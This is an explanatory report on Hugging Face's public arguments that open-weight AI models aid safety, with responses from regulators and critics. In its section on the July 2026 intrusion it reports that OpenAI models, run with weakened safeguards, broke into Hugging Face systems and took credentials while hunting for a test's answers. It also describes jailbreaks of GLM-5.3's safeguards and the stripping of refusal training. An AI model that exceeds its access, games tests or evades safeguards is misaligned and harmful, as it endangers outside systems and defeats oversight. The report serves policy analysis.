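# The Hugging Face blog in the debate over open AI models and safety: its influence and its critics

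## What has the Hugging Face blog argued about openness and safety?

Hugging Face is a French-American company that runs the largest website for sharing artificial intelligence models. Three French entrepreneurs founded it in New York in 2016, according to DW. Its central product is the Hub, a library where developers upload models and datasets for others to download. Another part of the site, Spaces, hosts applications that let visitors use models in a browser. In September 2026, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, reported in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* that the site had more than 18 million users, 3 million models, 500,000 datasets and 1 million applications.

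Hugging Face also takes part in debates over AI policy, most often on its blog. Its staff argue that open models are safer because more people can examine them. Critics answer that an open release also gives dangerous capabilities to people who will misuse them, and that nobody can take the release back.

### The blog and its authors

A group of employees who call themselves the Ethics and Society regulars began a newsletter on the blog in September 2022. *Ethics and Society Newsletter #1* (Hugging Face, 2022) traced the company's values to open-source programming, where outsiders can see and criticise every choice in the code. Hugging Face (2024) described its policy work as shared among researchers, engineers and lawyers, with no separate communications or government-affairs department in charge, so the same names recur. Irene Solaiman, for example, was listed first on the 2023 newsletter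 on openness and was the company's head of global policy by 2025.

Users of the site can also write posts labelled "Community Article", so the label alone does not show whether a post gives the company's view. Submissions to governments are more formal because the company answers an agency's questions under its own name. The blog may then publish a summary. Remarks to the press by Clément Delangue, the co-founder and chief executive, are separate from both.

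### Open and closed models

Training an AI model produces a large file of numbers, called weights or parameters, that determine how the model responds. The developer of a closed model keeps that file on its own servers. Users reach the model through an app or a programming interface (API), so the developer can filter requests, watch for abuse, suspend accounts or switch the model off. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the file, run it on their own hardware and change its behaviour with further training, known as fine-tuning.

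A developer can stop distributing an open-weight model but cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded. Deleting the file from the Hub prevents new downloads there, but anyone with a copy can still upload it elsewhere or share it by torrent, which transfers files directly between users.

A model can also be partly open. A developer can "gate" a model on the Hub, so that people must request access before downloading it. A developer can also release the weights without the training data or code, but much of what the blog says about transparency depends on those being available too.

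### The business and the sale to Nvidia

Hugging Face has a commercial interest in openness. It sells hosting to developers who want to run models without managing the hardware, and Fortune (2026) notes that it uses Nvidia's chips for this hosting. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia confirms it is buying Hugging Face for $12.93bn*, puts Hugging Face's revenue at about $150 million a year and attributes much of the site's popularity to its neutrality between chipmakers and cloud providers. A law that restricted the release of weights would reduce the supply of models this business depends on. This interest does not refute the company's arguments, but it is relevant when the company assures a government agency that platforms like its own can manage the risks.

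On 3 September 2026 Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. Huang promised that the Hub would stay open to models from every developer and that nobody would have to use Nvidia's hardware to build on it. Inside the Suits' *NVIDIA buys Hugging Face* (2026), an entry on a small website that tracks corporate promises, lists three commitments from Nvidia's filing with the US securities regulator: the platform will stay open, users will still be able to upload and download what they choose, and support for other chipmakers will continue. That list doesn't include the hardware promise, which appears in Huang's own posts, including the one on Nvidia's corporate blog.

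The deal has not closed, and Nvidia expects to complete it in the first half of 2027. *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026) relays that the US Justice Department is asking whether the deal would give Nvidia control of a key distribution point for AI that it could use to hurt rivals. Huang resigned on 11 November. Two days later, *Hugging Face défend l’IA open source après le départ de Jensen Huang* (Le Monde Informatique, 2026) described the purchase as still pending and reported that Delangue had restated his commitment to open-source AI.

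No major open-source ally of Hugging Face appears to have opposed the sale publicly, though others have raised doubts. In *NVIDIA acquires Hugging Face*, the technology company noze objects that the world's open-weight models depend on a single hub, whose address is the default in Hugging Face's software, and that the assurances of neutrality appear in a blog post. Axios' *Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal* (2026) warns that Nvidia could steer developers towards its own products and learn from seeing which models are gaining users. The sale also fits poorly with Hugging Face's past positions. Lilly (2026), in *It's Official*, recalls Delangue's view that concentration of power is the biggest risk in AI, and Fortune reports that the company had earlier refused $500 million from Nvidia, reportedly to avoid having one dominant investor.

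### The argument that transparency makes AI safer

The argument starts with who can examine a model. Training a large model costs so much that few people outside wealthy companies can do it, so most researchers can study one only if someone shares it after training. If nobody does, the developer decides who may test it. In its March 2024 submission to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department, Hugging Face wrote that developers may understate the harms of their own models, often without meaning to. It wanted organisations with no ties to the developer to have access.

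Outsiders can learn more from a model's weights than from an API. By running the model on their own machines, they can measure how much energy it uses, check whether it has memorised private text, test for hidden bias and find out whether its training data included the test questions. Through an API, they see only the outputs, and the provider may change the model or rewrite their prompts without telling them. With access to the training data as well, researchers can trace a harmful behaviour back to the material that produced it.

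The last step in the argument is that finding a flaw helps people reduce harm. Developers can clean the data for their next model, publish a warning, or recommend a safer alternative. Companies that run an open-weight model themselves can replace it without waiting for a supplier. Hugging Face gave the example of an attack that extracts part of a closed model through its API. Researchers developed the technique on Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta, which allowed them to expose the weakness before anyone used it at scale.

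Hugging Face made the same case to the Trump administration in March 2025. Its blog summary of the submission, *AI Policy @🤗: Response to the White House AI Action Plan RFI* (2025), appeals to decades of experience with the security of open-source software. It recommends fully transparent models for organisations that need the most extensive safety certification, and open-weight models on isolated computers for those worried about information leaks. It also acknowledges that different security needs call for different degrees of openness.

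Hugging Face's *Toward Community-Governed Safety* (2025) extends the argument from models to the rules that govern them. The post is labeled a "Community Article" but uses "we" to speak for the company. It responds to OpenAI's release of gpt-oss-safeguard, an open-weight model that sorts content according to a safety policy the user supplies. The post welcomes the tool but objects that OpenAI kept its own internal policies private. It argues that when a few companies write the rules in secret, their blind spots spread through the whole system, and the people affected cannot see or contest the failures. It proposes remedies that include public safety tests, shared definitions of risk and a say for groups outside the companies.

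The comparison with open-source software supports only part of this. A programmer can read source code to find and correct a faulty line, but nobody can read billions of weights that way. Outside inspection therefore mostly means running experiments on the model, which may miss behaviour that appears only in rare conditions. Fixes are also harder to spread, because although a website operator wants a security patch, someone who downloaded a model because it will produce abusive images has no reason to replace it with a version that won't.

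Hugging Face cited research showing that some attacks on safeguards (the training and filters that make a model refuse harmful requests) work on both open and closed models. It took this as a reason to study the weaknesses openly. But attackers can also inspect open-weight models and practice on them, and whether defenders gain more depends on how fast they act on what they find.

Hugging Face staff acknowledged early on that openness "faces the tension of less risk control", in the 2023 *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3*, titled "Ethical Openness". The newsletter rejected an "all-or-nothing" view of release. It said that if users flagged a model as high risk, the company could make it less visible on the site, ask the owner to gate it or make it private, or disable access. Other measures included warning labels, documentation of a model's social effects and licences that forbid certain uses.

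### The 2024 submission to NTIA

Hugging Face gave its fullest account of when openness is dangerous in its response to NTIA's request for comments on powerful models with widely available weights. It first distinguished between whether people can obtain a model's weights and how many people can use the system in practice, which the phrase "open model" conflates. A closed chatbot with a free website may reach far more people, including malicious ones, than a downloadable model that needs expensive hardware. On this view, a regulator who looks only at the release of weights will misjudge where the danger lies.

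The company also doubted that secrecy would last. It noted that OpenAI had offered GPT-3 only through an API, and that Meta and the BigScience research project had each released the weights of a large language model in 2022. The software company Databricks had reportedly trained a competitive model for $10 million. If capable models keep getting cheaper to reproduce, withholding one delays access to its capabilities for only a limited time. The length of that delay matters a good deal to anyone preparing a defence, but the company declined to give a general estimate.

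Hugging Face argued that the risks of most models resemble those of other software and depend on the context of use. It made an exception for systems built to cause harm, such as those designed for harassment or for non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), which includes sexual deepfakes of real people. It compared these systems to malware, which implies that a platform should remove them under its content policy but keep general-purpose models that somebody might misuse.

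That distinction is hard to maintain, because people can fine-tune a general model into one of the forbidden kind. The company's answer was to make this harder. Developers can leave dangerous material out of the training data, as the makers of the code-writing model StarCoder 2 did with known malware. Platforms can restrict the datasets that would-be abusers need for fine-tuning.

Hugging Face relied on moderation and gating to manage models after release. A platform can attach a warning, direct users to a safer model, restrict access or take the file down. The company claimed some advantages over closed services, whose owners may hesitate to withdraw a model that a profitable product depends on. It said it had acted against GPT-4chan, which produced a disproportionate amount of harassing text, and against models that copied a person's voice or likeness without consent. Asked whether anyone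 can regain control of weights already in circulation, it claimed only that removal "can help limit their spread". It conceded that updates and removals for models shared by torrent often depend on other channels.

Its test for when open weights are riskier than an API is the most exact part of the document. Any model, open or closed, adds to a threat if it opens a new line of attack or makes an attack cheaper, and if the attackers could not build a suitable model themselves. Open weights can then be worse than an API under three further conditions:

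- The attacker needs to fine-tune the model in a way the API does not allow.
- Software can easily recognise the harmful material as harmful.
- The API's safeguards withstand basic attempts to get around them.

Hugging Face reasons that a closed service offers extra protection only if its filters work. Malware code can look like ordinary software, and if the filter misses it, the attacker gets the same help from either kind of model. But the test is too strict if all three conditions must hold, because a closed provider can notice a suspicious pattern across many requests and cut off the customer even when no single request looks harmful. Hugging Face lists monitoring, rate limits and blocking users among the benefits of an API in the same submission. The conditions also depend on facts that change, so better filters at the closed companies would strengthen the case against open release.

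Hugging Face named non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), in images and video, as "the most serious and pressing" of the risks it considered. It cited how new the application is, how easily such images can be produced in bulk, how severe the harm is and the difference that openness makes. It was unusual for a company that hosts open models to admit that open release matters to the worst harm. The models involved are small enough for a moderately funded group to train one from scratch. They fall well below the computing thresholds governments were then proposing, such as the 10<sup>26</sup> training operations in President Biden's executive order on AI. Hugging Face concluded that rules should target harmful uses, whether the model is open or closed, and that any threshold should begin with voluntary reporting.

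This ranking dates from March 2024 and is based on harms that people could already observe. It gives little guidance on a future open model that could help a novice carry out a serious cyberattack. The company took up that subject in 2026.

### Where the staff accept limits

Hugging Face supports restricting access to some models. In the NTIA submission, it recommended gated repositories to give legitimate researchers access without a general release, and it accepted that models trained specifically on malware, hate speech or personal data may need different conditions. It also said that existing controls on the flow of information should apply in high-risk settings.

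In a talk the following year, *Access Considerations for Generative AI Systems Beyond Release*, Solaiman (2025) returned to the distinction between obtaining a model and being able to use it. She observed that the largest open-weight models cost too much for many researchers to run, and that the same expense keeps some harmful users out. She contrasted this with ChatGPT, which a man used to plan the January 2025 explosion of a Tesla Cybertruck outside a Trump hotel. Her example shows that a closed model can help an attacker. Her point about expense also implies that cheaper hardware and easier software will weaken one of the barriers that now limit the misuse of open models, and Hugging Face's own business is to make models easier to use.

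Hugging Face staff have also raised concerns about AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with some independence. An agent can take a harmful action whether its underlying model is open or closed. In a newsletter on agents, the staff called safety a key issue that leads to many of the other ethical concerns.

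## How far did governments adopt the blog's framings?

Between 2023 and 2025, governments reached several conclusions that Hugging Face had argued for. Influence is documented where an official text cites the company or its staff for a point. Where many others held the same view as the company and the government, it is better described as a shared position. In other cases, officials reached a similar conclusion for their own reasons, which is coincidence.

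### The origin of marginal risk

The idea that most shaped US policy on open models, marginal risk, did not begin on the Hugging Face blog. Marginal risk is the harm that a release adds beyond what people could already do with other tools. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting on openness in AI, describes an earlier policy brief in which Rishi Bommasani, Sayash Kapoor and others invited readers to judge open models against closed models or older technology.

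In February 2024 the idea became a method. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, defined marginal risk as the extent to which open models increase the risk of intentional misuse beyond closed models or existing technology, such as web search. Their method has six steps:

1. Name the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
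2. Establish how much risk exists without open models.
3. Describe the defences that already exist.
4. Present evidence of what open models add.
5. Estimate how easily people could defend against the addition.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. They said those studies could not show on their own that open models had increased the risk, but did not call them wrong.

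They then assessed two threats. They rated the marginal risk from automated searches for software vulnerabilities as low, partly because defenders can run the same searches. For this rating, they assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that more capable models would not give attackers the advantage. For non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), they found a considerable marginal risk, so the method doesn't always favour openness. People can fine-tune an open image model to depict a particular person, run it on a laptop and easily get around its safeguards.

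One of the paper's 25 authors, Yacine Jernite, worked at Hugging Face. Others worked at Meta, GitHub, Mozilla and EleutherAI, a non-profit AI laboratory, all of which had a stake in open development. The two lead authors were at Princeton and Stanford, and the authors did not write on behalf of their employers. Hugging Face cited the paper in its submission to NTIA the following month, for the point that the risks of AI should be weighed against those of non-AI systems.

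### The NTIA report

NTIA officials were already using the term "marginal risk" during the public comment period. According to CDO Magazine's *NTIA seeks feedback on risks and benefits of open weight AI models*, the agency's head, Alan Davidson, asked how the "marginal risks" of foreign adversaries using open-weight models compared with those of closed ones. In a submission that Stanford HAI (2024) published, Bommasani and others pressed the agency to adopt the concept. Open Source Initiative's *Compelling responses to NTIA’s AI Open Model Weights RFC* reports that the AI Alliance, an industry and research group, also wanted regulation to be based on independent research into marginal risk.

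The agency reported in July 2024. Under the definition in NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a risk is marginal only if it meets three conditions:

- It is greater when developers release the weights than when they keep them closed.
- It is greater than the risk from other technology, including search engines and smaller AI models.
- It comes from future releases and goes beyond the risk from weights that are already available.

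NTIA added the condition about existing weights. Kapoor and colleagues had named closed models and older technology, and left other points of comparison open. NTIA reasoned that because nobody can recall released weights, a restriction works best on models that are not yet out. The agency said this condition mattered most for policies that would restrict release.

NTIA found that open models increase the marginal risk from AI-generated child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate imagery, because they let people produce it quickly and in large quantities. It made this finding even though the image models responsible had fewer than 10 billion parameters and so fell outside the report's formal scope. It judged the marginal risk unclear for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

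The agency concluded that the evidence did not justify restricting open weights, but did not rule out restrictions in the future. It advised the government to monitor the risks, compare them with set thresholds, and act if models crossed them. Possible actions included limiting the release of some models and requiring platforms to keep restricted weights off their sites, which would directly affect Hugging Face. The agency admitted that the government could not yet monitor many of these risks or respond to them effectively.

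NTIA received 332 comments and cited Hugging Face's on narrow points. It used the submission to show that people can share weights outside hosting platforms and that fully open systems help researchers find flaws and biases. The agency expected open models to match the abilities of closed ones within months or years, and it cited Hugging Face's answer that "timelines vary" as a contrary view.

To support its use of marginal risk, NTIA listed the paper by Kapoor and colleagues and 17 commenters, including Microsoft, Meta, Mozilla and GitHub but not Hugging Face. The company and the agency shared this position, but the documented influence on NTIA came from the paper, whose definition the agency quotes word for word.

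The evidence of influence is stronger for the idea that openness is a spectrum. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, a 2023 paper by Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, covers the options between fully closed and fully open. NTIA cited it on that subject and quoted it on how long safety research takes between the stages of a gradual release. These citations document the influence of a research paper rather than the blog. NTIA also cited eight commenters who made the same point about a spectrum.

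### The problem of a drifting baseline

The main safety objection to marginal risk is that if each new release is compared with everything already available, every release raises the baseline for the next.

Suppose, for example, that criminals carry out 100 attacks a year without AI. Six developers then release open models one after another, each adding 5 attacks a year. The first release raises the total from 100 to 105, or 5%. The sixth raises it from 125 to 130, or only 4%. A regulator who blocks any release that adds more than 10% would approve all six, although together they add 30 attacks a year. If the regulator compared the running total with the original 100, the third release would exceed the limit.

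Responsibility can also disappear when several similar models exist. If any one of six equivalent models would be enough to cause all 30 extra attacks, withholding all six would prevent the attacks, but each developer could truthfully say that withholding only its own model would prevent none.

The first version of the example assumes the additions add up. If attackers can use the models interchangeably, a second, equally capable model adds little, and the total levels off. Drift is therefore most serious when each release is somewhat more capable than the last.

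NTIA conceded much of this. It wrote that distributing an unsafe open model is not wise just because other systems are equally unsafe. It also accepted that the evidence needed to justify a restriction might appear only after developers had released the models. Researchers mostly study models that are already out, and their results give limited information about the next one. But once a model has been released, a restriction can no longer contain it.

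Defenders of the marginal risk comparison reply that rules should not be stricter for open models than for equally risky alternatives, which was the agency's own reason for using the comparison. Kapoor and colleagues add that nobody should assume a closed release is safe, because people can also get around API safeguards. If an attacker can get the same help from a closed chatbot, banning the open model would burden researchers and prevent few attacks.

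That is a good argument for treating open and closed models consistently, but it doesn't settle how much total harm is acceptable. A government worried about the total could restrict both kinds of model. It could also keep the baseline fixed, since Kapoor and colleagues allow comparisons with hypothetical alternatives as well as with the present. They also warned that their method does not weigh risks against benefits or account for unforeseen dangers, and so cannot be the only basis for deciding whether to release a model.

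NTIA included a sample monitoring scheme that largely avoids the drifting baseline because it makes no allowance for similar models already in circulation. Officials would assess who could make a weapon with a model's help and where that person could get the materials. If someone with a specialised master's degree could do it with legally unrestricted supplies, officials would consider limiting access to either the models or the materials. But elsewhere the agency ties intervention to marginal risks that substantially outweigh marginal benefits, which brings the drifting baseline back.

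### The EU AI Act

In July 2023, while European institutions were negotiating the AI Act, Hugging Face joined EleutherAI, GitHub, Creative Commons, LAION and Open Future in publishing *Supporting Open Source and Open Science in the EU AI Act*. Hugging Face summarised the paper on its blog in *AI Policy @🤗: Open ML Considerations in the EU AI Act*, and GitHub presented it on its own blog in *How to get AI regulation right for open source*. The paper's requests therefore came from a coalition rather than Hugging Face alone.

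The coalition cited the app Lensa as an example of what outside scrutiny can find. Lensa turned personal photographs into illustrations, and it produced sexualised images of women. Because the data behind the underlying model was public, a reporter could find training images that made such images more likely. The coalition said AI needed standards, oversight and clear liability for harm as well as openness.

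It complained that Parliament's draft imposed duties that volunteers could not carry out. The draft required developers to have a quality management system, which needs staff who know the law, and to keep documentation for ten years. EleutherAI had operated for nearly three years as a volunteer group with no legal entity. Many collaborations also train models on computers they do not control, so they cannot accurately measure the energy used.

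The coalition made five requests, and the Act that came into force in August 2024 met most of them at least in part.

| Request in 2023 | Enacted text | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Define "AI components" | The Act has no formal definition, but its preamble describes what open-source components include | Partly met |
| Keep collaborative development and public repositories free of the Act's duties | The Act exempts open-source systems unless they are high-risk, prohibited or subject to certain transparency rules | Largely met |
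| Support an AI Office that works with open-source developers | The Act gives an AI Office a central role in overseeing general-purpose models | Largely met |
| Allow limited real-world testing under the research exemption | The general exemption for research before a product's launch excludes real-world testing | Refused |
| Set basic duties for all foundation models and heavier ones for some | The Act has two levels of duties and excuses many open models from part of the lower level | Met, with extra relief |

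The heavier duties apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Below that level, developers of open models are exempt from preparing the technical documentation that developers of closed models must provide to regulators and to companies building on their models. They still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. To qualify for the exemption, they must release the model under a licence that lets others use, change and share it, and publish its weights and information about its design and use.

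This relief from documentation requirements goes further than EleutherAI and its partners requested. They had proposed requiring technical documentation and risk assessment for every foundation model that developers put on the market. Open models with systemic risk do not get this relief.

The preamble also uses an argument familiar from Hugging Face. It treats publishing weights and design information as a form of transparency, but says that an open licence does not necessarily reveal much about the training data, so the duty to summarise that data remains.

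The match doesn't prove that the coalition changed the law. Parliament's draft already included the AI Office and the protection for public repositories, which the coalition asked negotiators to keep and improve. France, Germany and Italy also pressed for lighter rules on foundation models in late 2023. If the coalition influenced any provision, it was most likely the two levels of duties, since it had asked for something similar in detail. But without evidence that negotiators relied on the paper, this too counts as a shared position.

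Hugging Face more visibly influenced how developers understood the finished EU AI Act. Its *Open Source Developers Guide to the EU AI Act* warns that the Act may still apply to open-source models, mostly through documentation and existing copyright and privacy rules. Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* says that its guidance builds on that guide. This documents influence on an open-source ally, but not on a government.

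The company had less success with the EU's code of practice, which explains how developers of general-purpose models can comply with the AI Act. In March 2025, Hugging Face's *EU AI Act* (2025) objected that the third draft enshrined two of the "most problematic" categories of systemic risk and reduced transparency requirements overall. The final code, published that July, still required developers of the most powerful models to assess all four of the draft's main categories: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of human control.

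### The US AI Action Plan

In January 2025, President Trump revoked the order that led to the NTIA report. His administration then asked for ideas for an AI Action Plan and received more than 10,000 comments. In its comment, Hugging Face repeated its case for transparency and asked the government to treat open source and open science as fundamental to AI, which would include public research infrastructure and broad access to computing. It also asked for support for smaller, more efficient models.

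The plan, published in July 2025, matched the request most closely on open source. It encouraged open models, promised researchers and startups better access to computing, and called for NTIA to help smaller businesses adopt open models. It left developers to decide whether to release a model. As a policy document, it set priorities for federal agencies but did not create legal rights for developers.

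The plan supported openness for different reasons. Startups could build on open models without depending on one supplier, and organisations could keep sensitive data away from outside companies. Academics needed access to weights and data for rigorous experiments. The administration also wanted American models to become global standards. The point about sensitive data resembles Hugging Face's case for running models on isolated computers, but the plan did not adopt the broader claim that transparency makes AI safer.

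Hugging Face and the administration took the same position on computing and research access, as did many others in the field. Their agreement on promoting open models was more coincidental. The administration wanted above all to win a technological race, especially with China, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a strong open-weight model that January. Hugging Face's blog summary did not mention competition between countries.

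The plan also went further than NTIA, which had advised the government to hold off on restrictions while it watched for danger. The new administration promoted open release, though it also told the Commerce Department's AI testing centre to evaluate the most advanced systems for national security risks.

### Marginal risk in later laws and company policies

Other texts in 2025 also used versions of marginal risk, sometimes without naming it. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes information already publicly available in similar form from a source other than a foundation model. A developer cannot rely on this exclusion just because a rival's model gives the same answer, which removes one cause of drift.

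AI companies used looser baselines. Meta's *Frontier AI Framework*, from February 2025, assesses risk by whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic outcome, which depends partly on which other tools exist. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, revised in April 2025, uses the term "marginal risk." If another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its requirements. It must first judge that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and it must announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

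OpenAI's conditions would slow the decline in standards, but one company's release could still lower the standard at another. Neither company credits Hugging Face with the idea in its framework. Meta has a more direct link to the idea's origin, because Joelle Pineau, then a senior AI researcher there, co-wrote the paper by Kapoor and colleagues.

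## Do open models spread dangerous cyber capabilities or help defenders?

In a 2024 report, NTIA judged it unclear how much open models add to the risk of cyberattacks. The question became more pressing in April 2026, when the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model that could build working attacks on software by itself. Anthropic gave access only to trusted defenders, through a programme called Project Glasswing. Hugging Face responded the same month with a post arguing that defenders would do better with open tools.

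### The April 2026 argument

Hugging Face's *AI and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), by Margaret Mitchell, Yacine Jernite and Clément Delangue, starts from the claim that the power of Mythos comes from a whole system, not just the model. That system combines computing power, a model trained on large amounts of software data, speed, some autonomy, and scaffolding, which is the surrounding software that lets a model probe for flaws and test repairs. Other groups with enough security expertise could therefore build something comparable, perhaps with smaller and cheaper models. The Linux Foundation's *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* similarly argues that systems of several small models have often outperformed larger models because of how developers connected them.

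The model itself matters more than this suggests. In August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai, also called Zhipu AI, announced GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that more than doubled its predecessor's score on ExploitBench, a test of building attacks on known flaws. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* attributes the jump to training. Z.ai rewarded the model for finding flaws, and it also became much better at exploiting them, which Z.ai had not intended. The claim about systems is also awkward for Hugging Face, because attackers can write scaffolding and rent computers, but very few can train a leading model. An open release therefore gives them the part of the system they are least able to make.

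The post then describes software security as a race to detect a flaw, verify it, coordinate a response and distribute the fix. Many people can work on each stage in an open project, whereas only the vendor can see and repair closed code. Secrecy also protects closed code less than it once did, because AI helps outsiders reconstruct how a program works. These are good reasons to publish source code, but weaker reasons to publish model weights. For weights, the post argues more briefly that open models give defenders the same class of capabilities that attackers can obtain.

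Attackers can use open models too, sometimes faster than defenders. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) examined security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users. GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks for six releases of the browser, at roughly $1,000 each. Fixing flaws in public, which the post counts among the strengths of open development, gave attackers time to exploit them before users received the update. Developers can shorten that time by shipping fixes sooner.

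For defence, Hugging Face recommended "semi-autonomous" agents, which can take only specified kinds of action and need a person's approval for some steps. It argued that approval means little unless the person can see what the agent did and why, which open scaffolding and readable logs make easier. An organisation can also keep such logs when it uses a closed model, but it cannot inspect the model itself or fix it directly. Waiting for approval also takes time, and three months later the company faced an attacker that had no such delay.

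### The July 2026 intrusion

In July 2026 an autonomous AI system broke into part of Hugging Face's infrastructure and accessed some internal datasets and credentials. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported no evidence of tampering with the public models, datasets or Spaces. The company was still checking whether the intrusion had affected partner or customer data.

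To find out what the attacker had done, staff had to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events. They first tried leading closed models through commercial APIs. The requests contained real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked them because the safeguards could not distinguish an incident responder from an attacker. Staff then ran GLM-5.2, the open-weight predecessor of GLM-5.3, on the company's own machines. With it, they reconstructed the timeline, identified the credentials involved and separated real damage from decoys in hours instead of the days such work usually takes.

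A monitoring system that uses a language model to sort security alerts detected the intrusion, and the company did not name that model. Staff brought in GLM-5.2 afterwards to analyze the intrusion. GLM-5.2 is sometimes credited with the detection, but the disclosure does not support this.

Hugging Face did not yet know what had attacked it, and suggested either a closed model whose safeguards someone had bypassed or an unrestricted open-weight model. Both suggestions proved wrong when OpenAI (2026) announced on 21 July that the attack came from its own models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype that it never meant to release. OpenAI had reduced the models' refusals and turned off its usual filters to test how well they could hack, and the models attacked Hugging Face while looking for the test's answers.

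A closed developer's models carried out the attack, and keeping the weights private did not contain them. That counts against any policy based on the idea that only open release can lead to harm. But the models were running with weakened safeguards, and anyone can weaken the safeguards on an open-weight model. The intrusion therefore also shows what a highly capable model can do when its safeguards don't make it refuse.

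### How the lesson grew

The company concluded in its disclosure that, before an incident happens, defenders should choose and vet a capable model they can run themselves. It added that this was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models" and said it was sharing its experience with the providers concerned.

In a statement that OpenAI published with its account, Delangue said the incident proved that "AI safety won't be solved by any single company working in secret". He also said that the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Papadatos, a critic cited by the outlet, calls this overstated. GLM-5.2 analysed a log during the response, which is weak evidence about how many future attacks such a system could stop.

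The argument soon spread through the industry. On Friday 24 July, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Palantir and dozens of other companies signed a letter supporting open-weight AI. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reports that Google and OpenAI joined over the weekend, although both sell mostly closed models, and that Anthropic did not sign. Hugging Face also supported the letter.

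The following Monday, Nvidia launched the Open Secure AI Alliance, with Hugging Face as a founding partner. Nvidia's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* credits GLM-5.2 with helping to "contain the intrusion", a larger role than the analysis Hugging Face described. It concludes that defenders need frontier open models and asks policymakers to treat open models as "defensive assets, not liabilities". It accepts that people can misuse open models and remove their safeguards, and calls for rigorous evaluation and rules against malicious use. But it opposes "blanket restrictions", saying they would weaken defence and concentrate power in a few closed providers.

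In less than two weeks, the argument shifted from advice to keep a suitable model ready to opposition to restricting the most advanced open models. The incident supports the advice much better than it supports opposing restrictions. GLM-5.2 was already available and good enough for the job, even though it trailed the best closed models by months. A rule delaying the release of a stronger future model would not have taken GLM-5.2 away from Hugging Face.

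Most participants in this debate have money at stake. Hugging Face makes money from hosting open models, and Nvidia sells chips to the people who run them. The alliance also includes security companies that sell defensive products. Anthropic sells access to closed models, which compete with cheaper open ones. OpenAI's main business makes its signature harder to explain, but supporting open weights in general did not oblige it to release its own best models.

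### Verified access as an alternative

Closed providers can partly meet responders' needs by verifying customers' identities and relaxing safeguards for approved defenders. OpenAI does this through Trusted Access for Cyber, and added Hugging Face to the scheme after the intrusion. If Hugging Face had enrolled with a suitable provider beforehand, its staff might have been able to analyse the log without switching models.

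Verified access would not have kept attacker data and stolen credentials within Hugging Face's own systems, which was the other benefit the company reported. It also leaves the responder dependent on an outside company during an emergency. Here that company could have been OpenAI, whose models had carried out the attack, though neither company knew this when the analysis began. Verified access also helps only those who apply in time and pass the checks.

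Running an open model takes preparation too. In the comments on the disclosure, one reader asked whether a team without much hardware could use a smaller model, and another replied that running GLM-5.2 need not be very expensive. A sensible plan for an organisation that handles sensitive data would include both an open model on its own machines and approved access to a stronger closed one. Verified access would let governments limit the most dangerous releases with less harm to defenders, as long as adequate open models remained available for confidential work.

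### The evidence that capabilities spread

Critics of open release argue that it gives attackers a capable model that nobody can monitor or recall. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) makes this case in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026). It adds that anyone with the weights can often easily undo the safeguards that remain after release, such as training a model to refuse requests.

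AISI also measured how long open models take to catch up with closed ones. It gave models 70 short tasks, with difficulty ranging from the level of a technically trained novice to that of an expert with over ten years' experience. GLM-5.2 performed about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. On a longer test, a simulated attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it matched a closed model released almost seven months earlier. In 2025, the gap was six to ten months.

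These results have limits. The simulated networks had no active defenders, and there were fewer of them than short tasks, so AISI treated the longer gap as weaker evidence. AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open models, so it probably underestimated them slightly. Safeguards barely interfered with the testing. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, sometimes refused a task, but the testers got past this by asking again.

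In its 2024 submission to NTIA, Hugging Face declined to estimate how long withholding a model delays the spread of its abilities. AISI later estimated the delay at four to seven months for cyberattack abilities. Even a delay that short can be useful. Participants in Project Glasswing used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before comparable models became widely available.

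AISI cautioned that its figures did not predict whether open models would match the large advances that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had made in April. GLM-5.3 came close to matching them within five months. Its developer, Z.ai, recognised the danger and delayed releasing the weights. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company first gave access only to selected security partners.

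Anthropic published the most detailed case against that release, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, on 29 September. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. The same techniques failed against Anthropic's own safeguarded models. They concluded that GLM-5.3 significantly increases the capabilities available to malicious actors, but accepted that defenders can benefit too.

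The researchers tested the model's skill at building attacks in isolated environments, against targets that existed only for the study. Vonk (2026), in *Open weights, no brakes*, gives the results:

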